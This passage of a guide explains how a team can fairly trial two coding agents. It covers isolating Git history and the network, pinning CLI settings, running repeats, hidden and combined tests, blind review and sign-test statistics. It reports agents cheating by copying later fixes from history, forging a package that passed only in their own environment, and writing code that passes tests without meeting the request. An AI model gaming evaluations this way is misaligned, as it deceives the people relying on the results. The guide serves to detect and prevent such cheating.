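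A project's Git history may contain the solution to a test task. Superconductor, which sells custom benchmarks, tested agents on ten of its own merged pull requests. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* reports that 49 of 339 attempts found the original solution, and 32 of those reused it directly. Sixteen of the 49 ran in Codex and one in Claude Code, but the total number of attempts for each agent is missing, so their rates can't be compared. After Superconductor closed the gaps that exposed the solutions and repeated the affected runs, the top-ranked combination of model and harness fell to eighth.

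The safest way to keep the agent from finding the finished change in the repository's history is to delete that history and start a new repository with a single commit. But then the agent can't look up how older code came about, which is a normal part of debugging. Rajendhran's team kept the history up to the task's starting point and removed everything later, including links to the online copy. Either method works if someone checks that the finished change is gone.

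The agent also must not have web access, except to reach its model and perhaps a package library. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that, on a public benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 13.4 points with normal access, but by only 7.6 when Cursor hid the later history and restricted the network. Private code is harder to find online, but an agent with a developer's GitHub login can still reach it.

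The team should search the session logs for later commits, pull requests and downloads from GitHub, and check any change that matches the merged one almost line for line. *FrogNano* (2026) explains that reading old commits is ordinary debugging, but copying a later fix invalidates the attempt. If an agent copied one, the team should block access to it and run that task again with both agents.

### Give both agents the same instructions

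Both agents should get identical text containing what a colleague would need. For the express option, it would give the €9.90 price, state that free shipping doesn't cover it, and list the cart, invoice and email.

Instructions can favour one agent even if nobody intends it. For example, a developer who has used Claude Code for a year may never ask for subagents, which Codex usually starts only on request. The fairest solution is to have someone who knows each agent well spend the same amount of time, say two hours, adjusting its instructions on practice tasks that aren't in the trial. If adding one sentence fixes half of an agent's failures on those tasks, the original instructions were probably written for the other agent.

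The instructions should also say that nobody will answer questions during the run. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more work for a user who wasn't there. An agent that stops to ask whether it should update the email will fail the email test, even though a one-word reply would have solved the problem in normal use.

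### Fix the versions, settings and budget

Both programs can run from a script. The main settings come from Anthropic's *CLI reference* and OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode*:

| Purpose | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Run without a person | `claude -p` | `codex exec` |
| Allow edits and tests | `--permission-mode auto` | `--sandbox workspace-write` |
| Leave out personal settings | `--setting-sources project` | `--ignore-user-config` |
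| Turn off web tools | `--disallowedTools "WebSearch" "WebFetch"` | `web_search = "disabled"` |
| Save a detailed log | `--output-format stream-json --verbose` | `--json` |

The default settings can ruin a trial. `codex exec` starts in a read-only sandbox, and scripted Claude Code sessions start in Manual mode with nobody available to approve edits. Both problems show up as a series of empty diffs. Codex can also search the web when its commands are offline, so the team has to turn search off separately. `--ignore-user-config` discards that setting if it is in the personal configuration file, so a team using the flag must pass the setting on the command line.

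A model's full name is safer to use than a short name such as `opus`, because Anthropic changes which model the short name refers to. According to Crosley, recent versions of Codex can also change the reasoning effort during a conversation unless the user sets `reasoning_effort_override` to `false`.

Setting both agents to "high" effort doesn't make them equal. In *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Hallie (2026) explains that effort affects how many files Claude reads and how many steps it takes. The best setting to test for each agent is the one the team would pay for, which is probably the default for most teams.

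A time limit is the easiest budget to apply equally. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task and graded whatever the agent had produced by then. Turn limits don't work, because Codex counted an entire session as one turn in Khatri's study, so Khatri's script wrongly classified eight demanding tasks as trivial and dropped them. Claude Code can stop at a dollar limit, but it uses its own cost estimate and can overshoot.

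Updates are hard to avoid in a trial that lasts several days. The team should install one version of each program, turn off automatic updates and record the version and model with every run. It should also alternate between the agents task by task. A sudden change in cost or number of steps halfway through suggests that something changed on the provider's servers. To check, the team can repeat two of the first tasks at the end. If a model did change, the team should repeat all of that agent's runs.

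### Run each task three times

The same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reran models on 45 difficult tasks without changing anything, and typically 13% of the results changed. On 20 tasks, that would be two or three changed results. A team that runs each task only once could easily mistake this variation for a difference between the agents.

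Three runs per task is a reasonable compromise, with a task counting as solved if at least two pass. For 20 tasks and two agents, that means 120 runs. If each run costs as much as the express-delivery session, comparing Opus 5.5 with GPT-6 Astra would cost about $580 in tokens.

If the team has more money, it should usually add tasks rather than repeats. Khatri reached the same conclusion, although repeats did help in Khatri's simulation, where going from three to ten runs on 17 tasks raised the chance of detecting a 15-point difference from 13% to 58%. But 58% still isn't reliable, and it takes more than three times as many runs on tasks that may not represent the team's work.

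A team that will use each company's model in that company's agent doesn't need to test the models in other harnesses. Liu and Han ran Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and two other harnesses, and it solved 36 to 38 of the 45 tasks in each. However, they didn't include Codex, and some other models did much better in one harness than in another.

### Grade with hidden tests and blind reviewers

The agent should see the project's existing tests but not the ones used for grading. When it finishes, the team saves the agent's changes, applies them to a fresh copy of the project and runs the hidden tests there. Dan and colleagues needed this precaution because some agents forged a missing software package outside the project's files. The forgery passed in the environment where the agent had worked but failed in a clean copy.

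Tests can also reward a shortcut, such as adding the €9.90 express charge only in the cart because that is where the test checks for it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) guards against this with visible tests that check features separately and hidden tests that combine them. For the shop, a hidden test could order €60 of goods with express delivery and a gift card, then check the total on the invoice and in the email. An agent that passes every simple test but fails the combined ones has probably written code to pass the tests rather than to do what was requested.

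Tests are a poor measure of how easy code is to maintain, so people should also review one randomly chosen change per agent and task. Someone outside the review group first removes the agents' names, commit messages and pull-request descriptions, and gives each change a random label. Removing the commit messages matters because Claude Code tends to credit Claude in them, which would identify the agent. Two reviewers then decide separately whether they would merge each change, ask for corrections or reject it.

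The reviewers shouldn't reject a change merely because it differs from the one the team merged. Cognition had experts write reference solutions for FrontierCode 2.0, and in 80% of tasks these differed from the change the project had accepted. Better criteria are whether the code reuses existing functions, follows the project's conventions and has tests that would catch a real bug.

Reviewers may still recognise an agent by its style, for example if Claude writes more comments. The team can ask them to guess which agent wrote each change. Random guessing would get about 20 out of 40 right. A reviewer who gets 30 right can tell the agents apart, and their preferences may partly reflect loyalty to one agent.

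### Record cost, elapsed time and human time

Both programs can log their token use, which the team can convert to dollars at current prices. If the team has a subscription, the share of the weekly limit that each task uses is more relevant. Elapsed time should include retries and waiting for usage limits to reset.

Human time is the easiest cost to forget and often the largest. It includes preparing the task, answering questions, reviewing the change and repairing it. Once the team has these figures, it can use the retry formula from the cost section to calculate the price of a finished task.

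To test how well each agent works with a person, which unattended runs don't measure, the team can spend two more weeks on new jobs and toss a coin to decide which agent gets each one. The coin toss prevents developers from saving urgent bugs for the agent they know best. Each job should go to only one agent, because a developer who has just solved a problem with Codex will give Claude Code much better directions.

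### A score of 13 to 11

Suppose the first agent solves 13 of the 20 tasks and the second solves 11:

| | Second agent solves it | Second agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent solves it** | 8 | 5 |
| **First agent fails** | 3 | 4 |

The first agent leads by ten percentage points. Both agents solved the same eight tasks and failed the same four, so those 12 tasks don't show which is better. The comparison depends entirely on the other eight, of which the first agent solved five and the second solved three.

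If the agents were equally good, each of those eight tasks would be like a coin toss. The two-sided sign test gives the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences of eight tosses, and 56 + 28 + 8 + 1 = 93 of them have five or more heads. The result is:

**p = 2 × 93 ÷ 256 ≈ 0.73**

Two equally good agents would therefore produce a split at least this uneven about 73% of the time, so the trial gives no good reason to prefer the first agent's code.

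Even a 7–1 split isn't significant at the usual 5% level, because its p-value is 0.07. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) notes that the exact test can't reach 5% unless the agents differ on at least six tasks, and with only six, every difference must favor the same agent. The mid-p test is less strict and would count 7–1 as significant, with a p-value of 0.04. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the mid-p test detects real differences more often than the exact test. Either test is defensible if the team chooses it before seeing the results.

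### How many tasks would be enough

Now suppose that, over a very large number of tasks, the first agent alone would solve 25% and the second alone 15%. The agents differ on d = 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40 of tasks, and the first leads by δ = 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10. The number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting that lead at the 5% level is:

**n = [(1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²)) ÷ δ]²**

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With these numbers, n is about 310. The formula is from a 1987 paper by R. J. Connor, and Zarathu publishes code for it. The answer depends heavily on how often the agents disagree and how large the lead is:

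| First agent alone | Second agent alone | Lead | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 10 points | about 155 |
| 25% | 15% | 10 points | about 310 |
| 30% | 10% | 20 points | about 75 |
| 35% | 5% | 30 points | about 33 |

A trial of 310 tasks with three runs per task would cost about $9,000 in tokens for Opus 5.5 and Astra. Each reviewer would need 155 hours at 15 minutes per change. A large company might find that worthwhile, but most teams would spend more on the trial than they could gain from choosing the slightly better agent.

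With only 20 tasks, the exact test has about a 5% chance of detecting the ten-point lead. A small trial that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the agents are equally good. Published benchmarks also have margins of error because they use a limited number of tasks.

### What a small trial can still settle

Cost is much easier to compare than success. Every task gives a cost for both agents, so all 20 count, not just the eight on which they disagreed. If one agent is cheaper on 15 of the 20, the sign test gives a p-value of about 0.04. Liu and Han's results suggest that large cost differences are stable between runs. On one model, the most expensive harness cost 3.2 times as much as the cheapest in the first run and 4.0 times as much in the second, and the order of the harnesses was the same.

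If reviewers need less time for one agent's changes on 16 of 20 tasks, that is useful evidence even if both agents solve the same number. The average time matters too, because one four-hour repair could cancel out a saving of two minutes on most tasks.

A few tasks are enough to show whether an agent can open the team's issue tracker, run its test database and work under the company's permission rules. If either agent can't use a tool the team needs every day, a five-point lead on a benchmark won't make up for that.

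One serious accident, such as a deleted customer database, is a good reason to stop the trial and change the permissions. But if an agent causes no serious accidents in 60 runs, the true rate could still be about 5%, even if the runs are independent.

### Keep switching cheap, and know when to repeat the trial

A team doesn't have to make the perfect choice if it can switch easily. To make switching easier, it should keep its rules in one AGENTS.md file and longer procedures in ordinary scripts. If the command that sets up the test database exists only in a Claude Code plugin, Codex will seem worse at testing. The team should also write a short description of its hooks and connections to outside tools, so that someone can rebuild them in the other product.

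The shared file can be simple. Khatri found that AGENTS.md had no measurable effect on how many tasks either agent solved, although the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. In one project, the file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude Code ran the full suite less often and finished about 24% sooner, though this could be chance because the comparison covered only five tasks. Short facts like this are probably more useful than pages of general advice.

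Switching agents mainly takes people's time. If ten developers each need a day to learn the other agent, that is 80 hours. Saving five minutes a task would recover those hours after 960 tasks, or about 19 weeks at 50 tasks a week. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 in about ten weeks, so a saving that small may disappear before the team recovers the time. A monthly subscription is also easier to leave than an annual contract.

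The team should repeat the trial when a new model becomes the default, when prices or usage limits change a lot, or when its own work changes. The programs change too often for the team to repeat the trial after every update. Codex's terminal program had reached version 0.172.0 by 24 November, according to Crosley. After an update, checking the bill is usually enough. Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 consecutive releases of one harness did not significantly improve scores but nearly doubled token use.

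Repeating the comparison takes less work because the team already has the tasks, tests and scripts. The team should also rerun its current agent, since old results for one agent aren't comparable with new results for the other. Recent tasks can replace those that both agents now always solve, and the new trial should start with the projects that gave reviewers the most work.
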